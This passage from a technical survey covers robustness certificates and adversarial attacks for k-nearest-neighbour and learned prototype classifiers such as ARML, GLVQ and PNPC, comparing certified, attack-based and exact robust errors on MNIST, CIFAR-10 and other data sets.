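The triangle inequality gives a certificate that takes less computation. Moving the input by a distance r changes its distance to any training point by at most r, so the k nearest neighbours stay the same as long as r is less than half the difference between the distances to the k-th and the (k + 1)-th neighbour. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves a version of this result for learned distances that vary from place to place, where r is multiplied by a bound on how fast the distance can change. The formula for h(i, j) does not apply to such distances, because their bisectors need not be flat.

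In the first example, the third neighbour is at distance 2 and the fourth at distance 4, which gives a certificate of 1, half the exact distance. The certificate is smaller because it guarantees that the whole set of neighbours stays the same, although swapping one neighbour of the right class for another doesn't change the vote. With tens of thousands of training points, consecutive neighbours are often at nearly the same distance, which makes the certificate close to zero.

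A better certificate compares the classes separately. It is half the difference between the distance to the k′-th nearest wrong-class point and the distance to the k′-th nearest right-class point. In the example, these distances are 5 and 1, so the certificate is 2. For Euclidean distance, this certificate is never larger than the one from sorted bisectors, but it needs only one distance per training point instead of one per pair.

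Sitawarin and colleagues' outward search through Voronoi cells can provide a certificate as well as an attack. If the search has covered every cell within distance r of the input and found only correct labels, r is a certified radius. Crossing a cell boundary usually replaces one neighbour, so an input whose 11 neighbours all belong to the correct class is at least six crossings away from a wrong majority. Many crossings replace a neighbour with another of the same class, so a complete search soon becomes impractical as the number of neighbours, k, grows.

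Abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification, replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Applied to k-NN, it gives a range for each training point that contains its distance from every allowed input. In the first example with a radius of 1.4, the distances to −1 and 1 lie between 0 and 2.4, and every wrong-class point is at least 2.6 away. The two right-class points therefore always provide two of the three votes, so the label cannot change.

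Simple ranges lose information about how distances vary together. If the input can be anywhere from −1 to 1, its distance to a training point at 5 is between 4 and 6, and its distance to one at 6 is between 5 and 7. The ranges overlap, although the point at 5 is always closer. A more precise representation, the zonotope, records the distances as 5 − t and 6 − t, where t is the input, so the difference is always 1. Zonotopes are also approximate in more complicated calculations, so a verifier based on them can still fail to certify a robust input.

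In *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025) remove this remaining uncertainty. They divide the space into hypercubes and use a graph that orders training points by distance. Their method certifies an input exactly when no allowed change can alter its label. They report much higher certification rates than earlier methods, with practical running times on widely used data sets.

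This doesn't contradict the hardness results, which concern the worst case. Within a small region, most training points are too far away to enter the vote, and relatively few can change order in the distance ranking. An exact yes or no for each test input also gives the true robust error at the chosen radius, without computing ε\*.

### Do more neighbours make the classifier more robust?

Wang and colleagues compared their bounds for several values of k on Binary-MNIST, which contains only the digits 0 and 8. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for 100 correctly classified images.

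| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 2.268 | 2.230 | 2.201 | 2.193 | 2.183 |
| Quadratic-program attack | 2.494 | 3.089 | 3.417 | 3.636 | 3.786 |
| Straight-line attack | 2.894 | 3.718 | 3.903 | 4.085 | 4.173 |
| Class-mean attack | 5.282 | 5.241 | 5.205 | 5.191 | 5.176 |

From k = 1 to k = 9, the mean certificate falls by about 4%, while the best attack's mean rises by 52%. The true mean lies between 2.268 and 2.494 for k = 1 and between 2.183 and 3.786 for k = 9, so the change could be anywhere from a 12% fall to a 67% rise. The bounds therefore don't settle whether extra neighbours make the classifier more robust, although the certificates alone might suggest a slight loss and the best attack alone a large gain.

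The fall in the certificate is weak evidence about the classifier's robustness. As k grows, the formula takes a lower-ranked bisector distance for each wrong-class point, which makes the certificate smaller, and then selects a higher-ranked wrong-class point, which makes it larger. These effects nearly cancel on Binary-MNIST. The certificate is also looser for k above 1, which could account for the small decline that remains.

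The rise in the attack distance is also ambiguous. The quadratic-program attack chooses one group of k′ wrong-class points and finds the smallest change to the input that makes them all closer to it than any right-class point is. It then picks k′ − 1 right-class points whose constraints limited that change, drops those constraints and solves again. For k = 1 it tries one wrong-class point out of thousands, and the result is at most 10% too large on average. There are far more possible combinations for k = 9, and the attack still tries only one, so it may miss others that need a much smaller change.

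*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* studies the same question for unlimited training data. Let η(x) be the probability that an input at x has label 1 rather than 0. The paper proves that if k is fixed and η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, the distance from x to the nearest input with a different predicted label shrinks to zero as the training set grows. The proof assumes that the inputs have a probability density and that η is continuous near x.

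Suppose, for example, that 90% of the inputs around x have label 1. The minority label wins the vote in about one place in 36 with three neighbours, and in about one in 3,400 with 11. Using more neighbours makes such places rarer, but as the training points become denser, an attacker can eventually find one as close to x as they like.

Clean accuracy can remain high in the same situation. If the labels are uncertain enough that even the best possible classifier has a 10% error at every point, the accuracy of 1-NN tends to 82%, while its robust accuracy tends to zero at every positive radius.

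But the paper also proves that k-NN becomes robust wherever the best possible classifier is when k is at least of order √(dn log n), where n is the number of training points and d is the number of features. With k this large, the share of votes in every group of k neighbours is close to its expected value, so no group is misleading by chance. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, this bound is about 22,700 before any constant factor. That is more than a third of the training set, and the paper calls such values too high for practical use.

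The theorems leave a wide range of k undecided. Good accuracy only requires k to grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, and the paper leaves open whether robustness requires the much faster rate. The theorem about fixed k also doesn't apply where labels are certain. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) complements this by showing that 1-NN is robust if every point's label is certain. Most handwritten 0s and 8s are unambiguous, so the theory gives no strong reason to expect 1-NN to be fragile on Binary-MNIST.

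*Provably Robust Metric Learning*, by Wang and colleagues, provides more direct evidence on other data, with exact errors for 1-NN and both bounds for 11-NN. The following results are for Euclidean distance. Satimage consists of satellite measurements.

| Data and ℓ2 radius | 1-NN, exact | 11-NN, attack-based | 11-NN, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satimage, 0.15 | 0.642 | 0.237 | 0.579 |
| Pendigits, 0.3 | 0.606 | 0.248 | 0.577 |
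| USPS, 1.0 | 0.585 | 0.211 | 0.586 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.360 |

If both experiments used the same 1,000 test points, 11-NN is provably more robust than 1-NN on Satimage and Pendigits, because even its certified error is lower than the exact error of 1-NN. On USPS the proof fails by a single test point, and on MNIST the gap between the attack-based and certified errors of 11-NN is too wide to decide. The attack-based error of 11-NN does not exceed the exact error of 1-NN at any positive radius on any of the six data sets, so the results never prove that extra neighbours reduce robustness. They also don't prove that voting helps on every data set, or that it helps as much as the attack-based errors suggest.

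### Training the distance on a certificate

Changing k is one way to alter a nearest-neighbour classifier, and changing its distance is another. A Mahalanobis distance gives features different weights and can combine them. In its squared form it is

d_M(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), with M = GᵀG.

This equals the squared Euclidean distance between Gx and Gx′, so the classifier works like ordinary k-NN on transformed inputs. But the attacker still changes the original features, and the threat model measures that change with the ordinary ℓ2 norm.

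Suppose an attacker wants to bring x at least as close to a wrong-class point x⁻ as to a right-class point x⁺. The squared terms in the change δ cancel as before, leaving the condition

δ · M(x⁻ − x⁺) ≥ (d_M(x, x⁻) − d_M(x, x⁺)) / 2.

The bisector is therefore still flat. When x starts closer to x⁺, the distance to the bisector is the right-hand side divided by the length of the vector on the left:

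h = (d_M(x, x⁻) − d_M(x, x⁺)) / (2‖M(x⁻ − x⁺)‖).

If x starts closer to x⁻, h is zero. Putting these values into the same sorting formula gives a certificate for k-NN with any Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose x = (0, 0), x⁺ = (0, 1) and x⁻ = (3, 0), and the squared distance gives the first feature weight 1 and the second weight m. With m = 1 (Euclidean distance), the bisector is 1.26 away from x. With m = 4 it is only 0.5 away, because x differs from x⁺ in the second feature and the larger weight increases that difference. With m = 0 the classifier ignores the second feature and the bisector is 1.5 away. Multiplying M by ten doesn't move the bisector, because the factor cancels in h. A training method therefore can't inflate the certificate just by scaling up all distances.

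Training M only for accuracy can greatly reduce robustness. Suppose one feature always differs by 0.1 between two classes, and all the others are noisy. A distance that gives this feature a very large weight classifies very accurately, but an attacker can reach the boundary by changing that feature alone by about 0.05.

Adversarially Robust Metric Learning (ARML) instead trains M to make the training examples' certificates large. Wang and colleagues compute each example's certificate with that example left out of the training set, because otherwise it would be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. They also let h become negative when the input is closer to the wrong-class point, so that training can still use misclassified examples to adjust M.

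The full certificate takes too long to recompute at every training step, so ARML randomly picks one of the ten nearest right-class points and one of the ten nearest wrong-class points, and adjusts M to increase h for that pair. As a result, the training objective doesn't depend on k, and training no longer maximises a proved bound. The errors Wang and colleagues report after training are still valid, because they come from the exact method for 1-NN and from the full certificate for 11-NN.

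The added training time is moderate. For 100 training iterations on USPS, ARML took 146 seconds on a CPU, compared with 66 for LMNN and 481 for NCA, two older methods. On a GPU, ARML took about 11 seconds.

### What the results prove about ARML

Wang and colleagues compared ARML with Euclidean distance and four methods that train M for accuracy. The exact robust errors for 1-NN on 1,000 MNIST images are as follows.

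| Distance | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARML | 0.024 | 0.089 | 0.222 | 0.455 | 0.757 |
| Euclidean | 0.033 | 0.112 | 0.274 | 0.521 | 0.788 |
| NCA | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.452 | 0.839 | 0.977 |
| ITML | 0.073 | 0.571 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LMNN | 0.032 | 0.641 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LFDA | 0.152 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

NCA and LMNN have slightly lower clean errors than Euclidean distance but are much less robust. A change of size 1 can fool the LMNN classifier on all but one of the 1,000 images. ARML has the lowest error at every radius. At radius 1, its error is 0.222, compared with 0.274 for Euclidean distance. Both numbers are exact, so ARML's advantage is certain for the tested images. Extending that result to all images of this kind would require a difference of 0.086 under the Hoeffding allowance, and the difference is only 0.052.

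ARML's improvement over Euclidean distance varies widely between data sets. On Splice at radius 0.2, ARML reduces the exact error from 0.677 to 0.370, but it also reduces the clean error from 0.320 to 0.130, so part of the improvement is better classification. On Pendigits at the same radius, the errors are 0.347 and 0.344, a difference of three test examples. On USPS, the two distances have identical errors at radii 2.0 and 2.5. ARML's advantage over the other learned distances is usually much larger than its advantage over Euclidean distance.

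For 11-NN, the exact errors are unknown, so the next table gives intervals from the attack-based to the certified error on MNIST.

| Distance | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARML | 0.055–0.101 | 0.077–0.276 | 0.109–0.537 |
| Euclidean | 0.063–0.134 | 0.104–0.360 | 0.155–0.618 |
| NCA | 0.063–0.175 | 0.120–0.528 | 0.216–0.870 |
| ITML | 0.218–0.731 | 0.355–0.943 | 0.510–1.000 |
| LMNN | 0.121–0.669 | 0.336–1.000 | 0.775–1.000 |
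| LFDA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At radius 1, the exact errors settled whether ARML or Euclidean distance is more robust for 1-NN, but under the ranking rule the question remains open for 11-NN. At radius 1.5, the bounds prove that both ARML (robust error at most 0.537) and Euclidean distance (at most 0.618) are more robust than LMNN (at least 0.775).

The bounds can rank two methods at one radius but fail to rank them at a larger one. They prove that ARML is more robust than ITML at radii 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 the two methods' intervals overlap slightly. LFDA needs no certificate because the attack fooled it on every image.

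The 11-NN bounds prove that ARML is more robust than Euclidean distance on only one of the six data sets, Splice. At radius 0.2, ARML's certified error is 0.345, below the Euclidean attack-based error of 0.526. The bounds prove this at radii from 0.1 to 0.4 but not at 0.5.

The exact 1-NN results show that, for k = 1, ARML's lower certified errors are not due only to a better fit to the certification method, even though ARML trains on a simplified certificate. For 11-NN on MNIST, ARML's attack-based errors are also lower than the Euclidean ones at every positive radius. This is encouraging but not proof, because the attack may miss more failures for one distance than for the other.

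Reviewers of Wang and colleagues' paper raised a different objection, that the competing methods were old and four of the data sets were easy. One reviewer also listed several papers on adversarial metric learning that the experiments did not include. Wang and colleagues reply in the published version that those papers mostly use adversarial training to improve accuracy, or use metric learning to help train neural networks. The experiments therefore support ARML over standard learned distances, but give little information about how it compares with other methods designed for robustness.

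### How much of the gap comes from the attack

For 11-NN, the certificate gives an upper bound on robust error, and the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels, gives a lower bound. For Euclidean distance on MNIST, the gap between them grows from 0.071 at radius 0.5 to 0.256 at radius 1 and 0.713 at radius 2.5. This gap could be due entirely to a loose certificate or entirely to a weak attack.

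As a rough comparison, 1-NN has an exact error of 0.945 at radius 2.5, while the attack on 11-NN finds failures for only 0.262 of the images. If the attack were accurate, ten extra neighbours would have made the classifier robust on about another 68% of the images. That would be a remarkable improvement, and a weak attack is an obvious alternative explanation.

Suppose instead that 11-NN were exactly as robust as 1-NN, and that the Boundary Attack always found changes larger than necessary by the same factor. Interpolating between the exact 1-NN errors shows that a factor between 2.2 and 2.6 would reproduce the 11-NN attack results at all five positive radii. Such a factor is plausible, because Yang and colleagues found that a different label-only attack on 1-NN under the ℓ∞ norm made changes 1.4 to 4.8 times larger than necessary on average, depending on the data set.

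This calculation doesn't prove that the attack causes most of the gap. On Binary-MNIST, the quadratic-program attack, which uses the training points directly, also finds much larger distances as k grows, so part of the difference between 1-NN and 11-NN may be real. The certificate loses accuracy when several neighbours vote, and loses more when there are ten classes. The Boundary Attack also works well on some of these classifiers. At radius 2, it fools LMNN on 97.2% of the images.

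Two experiments would help separate the causes. The first would run the Boundary Attack on 1-NN with the same images and settings, to measure how far it overshoots the exact distances. The second would run the quadratic-program attack on 11-NN and keep the smaller of the changes found by the two attacks for each image. This would raise the lower ends of the intervals wherever the Boundary Attack had missed a failure. If the lower ends barely moved, the certificate would be the more likely source of the gap, though only an exact method could confirm this.

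## Certificates for prototype classifiers

A prototype classifier follows the same rule as 1-NN, so the exact method and the bisector certificate for 1-NN apply to it unchanged. But a classifier for MNIST may have a few thousand prototypes instead of 60,000 training examples, and training can move the prototypes. A certificate that takes little computation can therefore be used to train the prototypes as well as to evaluate the classifier.

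### The hypothesis margin

Let z be a correctly classified input, d⁺ its distance to the nearest right-class prototype and d⁻ its distance to the nearest wrong-class prototype. Suppose an attacker moves z by a distance r. By the triangle inequality, the new point is at most d⁺ + r from that right-class prototype and at least d⁻ − r from every wrong-class prototype. The label stays correct as long as d⁺ + r is less than d⁻ − r, so

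L(z) = (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

is a certificate. If z is misclassified, the formula is negative and the certificate is zero.

Saralajew and colleagues call this quantity the hypothesis margin. The classifier has already computed both distances, so the certificate takes only one more arithmetic operation. Their upper bound on the robust test error at radius ε is the share of test inputs with

d⁻ − d⁺ ≤ 2ε.

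The name comes from older work on how far the prototypes can move before a fixed input changes its label. Khan and colleagues trace it to Koby Crammer and colleagues, who showed in 2002 that LVQ-type training maximises this margin. The margin is also (d⁻ − d⁺)/2, because in the worst case the right-class prototypes move directly away from the input and the wrong-class ones move directly towards it.

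The certificate can also be proved by considering movements of the prototypes instead of the input. Moving the input by δ changes its distances to the prototypes in the same way as moving every prototype by −δ. So if moving the prototypes by no more than the margin cannot change the label, moving the input by no more than the margin cannot either. The margin can be smaller than the distance an attacker needs to move the input to change its label, because it allows for each prototype moving in its own direction, while moving the input is equivalent to shifting all the prototypes together.

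In the planar example used for the exact method, the nearest point of the right class is 2 away and the point of the wrong class is 4 away. The margin is 1.0, while the bisectors give 1.414 and the exact distance is 1.700.

For Euclidean distance, the loss has a simple form. If w⁺ and w⁻ are the two nearest prototypes, then

distance to their bisector = margin × (d⁺ + d⁻) / ‖w⁻ − w⁺‖.

The factor on the right is at least 1, and equals 1 only when the input lies on the line segment between the prototypes. For example, if an image is 6 and 7 away from two prototypes that are 5 apart, its margin is 0.5, but the bisector is 1.3 away. Saralajew and colleagues call their bound tight, meaning in their theorem that it is exact for some inputs, such as one that coincides with a prototype. The bound can still be far too small for most inputs.

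### Seminorms and other distances

The certificate holds for any seminorm. A seminorm obeys the same rules as a norm except that it can assign size zero to a nonzero change. For example, a seminorm might measure only the first of two features. A change to the second feature then has size zero, but it also leaves every distance the same, so it can't affect the label.

The classifier and the attacker must use the same seminorm, which matters for classifiers that learn their distance. If training multiplies one feature by ten, a margin of 1 in the learned distance protects against a change of only 0.1 in that feature. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, found that a version of GLVQ with a learned distance was consistently the least robust model they attacked. A possible explanation from the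 later theory is that training enlarged the margins in the learned distance, while the attacks used ordinary norms.

The certificate also holds for generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ), where each prototype is a flat surface rather than a single point. The points on the surface represent variations within a class. The distance to the surface still changes by at most r when the input moves by r, so the proof is the same. Voráček and Hein show that the triangle inequality is enough for the proof, without the other properties of a seminorm. The certificate therefore also covers inputs that are not lists of numbers, such as words compared by edit distance.

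A certificate in one norm can be converted to another, sometimes with a much smaller radius. The ℓ1 size of a change is never smaller than its ℓ2 size, so an ℓ2 margin is also valid against an ℓ1 attacker. But in an image with n pixels, a change of ℓ∞ size ε can have an ℓ2 size of up to ε√n. For MNIST, √784 is 28, so an image needs an ℓ2 margin of more than 2.8 to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 by this conversion.

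### Training with a triplet loss

A triplet loss compares a training example with a right-class point and a wrong-class point. Saralajew and colleagues consider the average over the training examples of

max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 2ε).

An example adds nothing to the loss once its margin reaches ε. Until then, training moves the nearest prototype of the correct class closer, which reduces d⁺, and moves the nearest prototype of a wrong class away, which increases d⁻. Both changes enlarge the margin, so training on this loss directly improves the certificates of the training examples.

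GLVQ instead minimises (d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻), the quantity introduced at the start of this report. Its slope is

- 2d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻)² with respect to d⁺, which is positive;
- −2d⁺/(d⁺ + d⁻)² with respect to d⁻, which is negative.

Training therefore moves the prototypes in the same directions as before. The denominator makes training more stable but changes how much each example counts. Distances of 2 and 3 give a loss of −0.2, and distances of 20 and 21 give −0.024, although the margin is 0.5 in both cases.

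The GLVQ cost has no target radius, yet it usually gave better certificates at almost every radius than the loss with a chosen ε. Saralajew and colleagues also advise against stopping training when the clean error levels off, because the certified error can keep improving as long as the loss does. Tracking the certified error takes almost no extra time.

They used squared distances in the cost for their ℓ2 classifiers. The difference (d⁻)² − (d⁺)² is twice the distance from the input to the bisector of the two prototypes, multiplied by the distance between the prototypes. Training on this difference can therefore move the actual decision boundary away from an input even if the input's margin stays small.

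### What the margin could certify

The following table gives the main results of Saralajew and colleagues. The attack-based errors come from a 200-step gradient attack for ℓ∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2.

| Data and radius | Classifier | Clean error | Attack-based error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | GLVQ | 3.7% | 16.4% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | GLVQ | 59.4% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
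| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | GLVQ | 4.2% | 32.4% | 65.6% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | GTLVQ | 2.9% | 25.9% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | GLVQ | 51.4% | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | GTLVQ | 40.5% | 49.0% | 56.0% |

The gap between certified and attack-based error is small under ℓ∞ but more than 29 percentage points for both ℓ2 classifiers on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, GTLVQ is provably more robust than GLVQ under ℓ2, because its certified error of 56.0% is below GLVQ's attack-based error of 58.4%. On MNIST, the bounds are too far apart to prove this.

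Saralajew and colleagues report that GLVQ certifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 15 seconds, the time randomized smoothing takes to certify one.

Robust soft LVQ turns distances to prototypes into probabilities and trains on cross-entropy instead of a triplet loss. It had the lowest clean error on MNIST of the classifiers tested, 1.7%, but the attack fooled it on every image at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. This is consistent with the theory that triplet losses produce robustness, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss because robust soft LVQ also uses a different decision rule.

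On three small tabular data sets, GLVQ's certified errors were similar to those of tree ensembles trained for robustness. On a breast cancer data set at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, GLVQ had a certified error of 7.3% and the best ensemble 6.6%, a difference of one patient sample out of 137. Saralajew and colleagues trained each GLVQ model several times and kept the run with the lowest certified test error. The bounds are valid for the tested inputs, but this selection makes them slightly optimistic as estimates of the error on new inputs.

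Computing the margin doesn't require the true label, so a classifier can also use it to screen incoming images. If an image has a margin above ε, every image within ε of it has the same predicted label, so an attacker limited to changes of size ε can't have changed that label. Rejecting all images with a margin of ε or less therefore stops all successful attacks of this size. The classifier also rejects some unaltered images: about 6% of the MNIST test set at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and 20% at 0.3.

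### Bisectors and exact distances

Voráček and Hein replace the margin with the bisector certificate. For each wrong-class prototype, they find the largest distance from the input to a bisector between that prototype and a right-class prototype. The certificate is the smallest of these distances, as for 1-NN. Their MNIST classifier has 400 prototypes per class, so each image has 1.44 million pairs of a right-class and a wrong-class prototype.

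A shortcut uses only the nearest right-class prototype, which leaves 3,600 bisectors to compute. The resulting certificate is at least as large as the margin, because the factor (d⁺ + d⁻)/‖w⁻ − w⁺‖ is at least 1 for every pair. In the planar example, the shortcut gives 1.342, between the margin of 1.0 and the full bisector certificate of 1.414.

The formula also works directly for other attackers, without the costly conversion between norms. For a classifier that uses Euclidean distance, the distance to a bisector is

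(‖z − w⁻‖² − ‖z − w⁺‖²) / (2‖w⁻ − w⁺‖\*),

where ‖·‖\* is the ℓ∞ norm for an ℓ1 attacker, the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attacker and the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attacker. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and an input at (0.5, 0.5), this gives 1, 0.71 and 0.5, the three distances found earlier for the same points.

A simple test can show that the certificate is exact. It finds the point nearest the input on the bisector that determines the certificate. If that bisector's wrong-class prototype is at least as close to this point as every right-class prototype, the point is a successful attack. Its distance from the input equals the certificate, so neither the attack nor the certificate can be improved. In the planar example, the nearest point is (1, −1), which is closer to the right-class prototype (0, −2) than to the wrong-class prototype, so the test fails and the exact distance has to be computed.

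On MNIST, this test settled 32.6% of the correctly classified images for the ℓ2 attacker. On CIFAR-10, it settled 73.0% for a GLVQ classifier with 1,280 prototypes. Each remaining image required solving quadratic programs, as for 1-NN, but only 1.77 on average for MNIST and 1.35 for CIFAR-10. Exact certification took about half a second per MNIST image and a quarter of a second per CIFAR-10 image.

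### Valid pixel values

Voráček and Hein also require every pixel of the altered image to stay between 0 and 1. Moving the image straight towards a bisector finds the nearest valid point on it under ℓ2, provided that each pixel that reaches 0 or 1 stays there while the others keep changing. Sorting the pixels by when they reach 0 or 1 makes this fast.

The limits on pixel values matter on MNIST because most of each image is black. A real attacker can only brighten black pixels, but without the limits an attacker could also make them darker than black.

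### Training on the better bound

The shortcut is fast enough to use during training. Voráček and Hein call the resulting classifier PNPC, for provably adversarially robust nearest prototype classifier. They choose the prototypes to maximise the average of

min(L(z), R)

over the training examples, where L is the bisector certificate and R is a chosen cap. Without the cap, training could give a few examples enormous certificates at the expense of the others. As in ARML, L is negative for a misclassified example.

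For correctly classified examples, this average equals the area under the certified accuracy curve from radius 0 to R. Suppose three examples have certificates of 0.5, 1 and 3, and the cap R is 2. The average is (0.5 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.17. Certified accuracy is 100% up to radius 0.5, 67% from 0.5 to 1, and 33% from 1 to 2, so the area under the curve is also 1.17. The GLVQ cost can't be interpreted this way because it divides by the sum of the distances.

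Training takes a few hours on a laptop. The next table gives exact robust accuracies on MNIST under ℓ2.

| Classifier | Clean | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.58 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| 1-NN | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |

Learning the prototypes makes a large difference to robustness. GLVQ has lower clean accuracy than 1-NN, but its robust error at radius 1.58 is almost 20 points lower.

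PNPC beats GLVQ at every radius in the table. For 10,000 test images, the Hoeffding allowance for comparing two classifiers is 2.7 points. PNPC's 5.9-point lead at radius 1.58 is therefore large enough to extend to the population, if nobody used the test images for tuning. Its 2.6-point lead at radius 2 is slightly too small.

PNPC's lead may not come only from its better training objective. It also has more prototypes per class than GLVQ (400 against 256), and the 2019 attack results of Saralajew and colleagues suggest that more prototypes make these classifiers more robust. On CIFAR-10, however, PNPC has more than six times as many prototypes as GLVQ, but its robust accuracy is only slightly higher at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (41.9% against 41.5%), and the advantage disappears at larger radii (36.4% against 37.9% at 0.25).

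### How close the certificates come

Voráček and Hein computed all the bounds for the same PNPC classifier on MNIST. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance over the test set.

| Method | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis margin | 0.39 |
| Bisectors | 1.86 |
| Bisectors with pixel limits | 1.96 |
| Exact, with pixel limits | 1.99 |

The margin certifies about a fifth of the exact distance on average. The bisectors bring the certificate to within 7% of the exact distance, and pixel limits bring it to within 2%. Computing the certificate with pixel limits for all 10,000 images took 33 seconds, about a hundredth of the time for the exact distances. A faster version took under two seconds and certified an accuracy of 67% at radius 1.58, where the exact figure is 73.0%.

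This comparison is somewhat biased against the margin, because PNPC's training enlarges the bisector distances, not the margin. GLVQ is a better test, since its training does enlarge the margin. On MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the margin certified a robust accuracy of 34.4% for GLVQ. Voráček and Hein computed the same classifier's exact robust accuracy as 67.1%, almost twice as high.

Their exact results also show how well the earlier attacks worked. The table below combines these results with the bounds from Saralajew and colleagues for the GLVQ classifiers trained with Euclidean distance. The margin certificates for ℓ∞ use the conversion between norms.

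| Data and radius | Attack-based error | Exact error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | 32.4% | 32.9% | 65.6% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 18.5% | 19.1% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 58.4% | 58.5% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 64.5% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The attacks missed less than one percentage point in every row, so almost the entire gap between the two bounds came from the certificates. The two bounds alone could not have shown this. Ranking the classifiers by certified accuracy would also have given the wrong order. GLVQ's certified accuracy is 34.4%, below 1-NN's 47.3%, which is exact, but GLVQ is much more robust.

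An exact method for Euclidean prototypes also makes it possible to combine threat models. On MNIST, Voráček and Hein report that PNPC has a robust accuracy of 96.2% for ℓ1 changes of up to 1, 95.6% for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.3 and 85.8% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. The accuracy is also 85.8% against an attacker who may choose any of the three, so adding the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks to the ℓ∞ attack does not lower it at these radii.

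### Which cases are tractable

Exact computation is possible for Euclidean prototypes because their bisectors are flat. Voráček and Hein analysed the other combinations of classifier distance and attack norm. In the table, "tractable" means the exact distance with pixel limits can be computed in polynomial time, and "hard" means the problem is NP-hard.

| Classifier's distance | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
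|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Hard, even for one bisector | Hard, even for one bisector | Tractable |
| ℓ2 | Tractable | Tractable | Tractable |
| ℓ∞ | Hard, but bisectors are easy | Hard, but bisectors are easy | Hard, but bisectors are easy |

The hard cases in the first row come from the knapsack problem, as in the proof by Barceló and colleagues, because the attacker must choose which pixels are worth changing. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by up to ε independently, so the best strategy is to move each one towards the wrong-class prototype until it has changed by ε or reached the prototype's value. This change is the best against every right-class prototype at once, so the bisector certificate is exact.

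The case in the bottom row is hard for a different reason. Voráček and Hein start from 3-SAT, as Kantchelian and colleagues did for tree ensembles, and reduce it to finding any valid input that the classifier misclassifies. They represent each variable by a pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and add one extra pixel. The only wrong-class prototype has the value 3 at the extra pixel and 0 elsewhere. Since no pixel in a valid input can exceed 1, every valid input is at least 2 away from this prototype under ℓ∞.

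Each clause becomes a right-class prototype with the value −1 at each variable that should be true, 2 at each variable that should be false, and 0 elsewhere. The clause "a or not b or c" gives (−1, 2, −1, 0), with the extra pixel last. A valid input is at most 2 away from this prototype, and exactly 2 away only if a = 1, b = 0 or c = 1, which is when the clause holds.

To fool the classifier, an input must be at least as close to the wrong-class prototype as to every right-class one. This requires a distance of exactly 2 from every right-class prototype, so the input has to satisfy every clause. Finding such an input is as hard as 3-SAT even with no limit on the distance of the attack, so the attack norm makes no difference. The proof depends on a wrong-class prototype with a value that no valid image can contain. Otherwise that prototype would be a misclassified input, and the search would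 be trivial, as it is for 1-NN.

### Narrowing the gap under ℓ∞

For prototypes with ℓ∞ distance, the exact method is infeasible in general, but bisector certificates are easy to compute. The margin alone already gives a good certificate. Voráček and Hein report mean certificates on MNIST of 0.3545 from the margin, 0.3560 from bisectors and 0.3616 from bisectors with pixel limits.

The margin assumes that a perturbation of size ε can bring the input closer to the wrong-class prototype by ε and move it away from the right-class one by ε at the same time. Under ℓ2, this is possible only if the two prototypes lie in opposite directions from the input. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε. Changes to many pixels can bring the input closer to the wrong-class prototype while a change to a different pixel moves it away from the right-class one, so the attacker can often nearly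 achieve the margin's worst case.

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the original bounds put GLVQ's robust accuracy on MNIST between 79.4% and 83.6%, a gap of 4.2 points. Voráček and Hein used bisectors, pixel limits and AutoAttack to narrow the range to between 80.8% and 81.0%, a gap of 0.3 points before rounding. The stronger attack closed 2.6 points of the gap and the better certificate closed 1.3. The original gap therefore came mainly from the attack, whereas for the ℓ2 classifier it came mainly from the certificate.

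The narrow intervals are enough to rank GLVQ and the ℓ∞ version of PNPC, and the order depends on the radius.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.76–81.04% | 61.29–62.94% |
| PNPC | 78.68–78.86% | 65.58–65.96% |

GLVQ is proved more robust on the test set at radius 0.3, and PNPC at 0.4.

### Two exact answers for 1-NN

Voráček and Hein computed exact robust errors for Euclidean 1-NN on MNIST, as did Wang and colleagues, but the two sets of results differ. At radius 1.5, both papers report 52.1%, one as an accuracy and the other as an error. The results below are all converted to errors.

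| ℓ2 radius | Voráček and Hein | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
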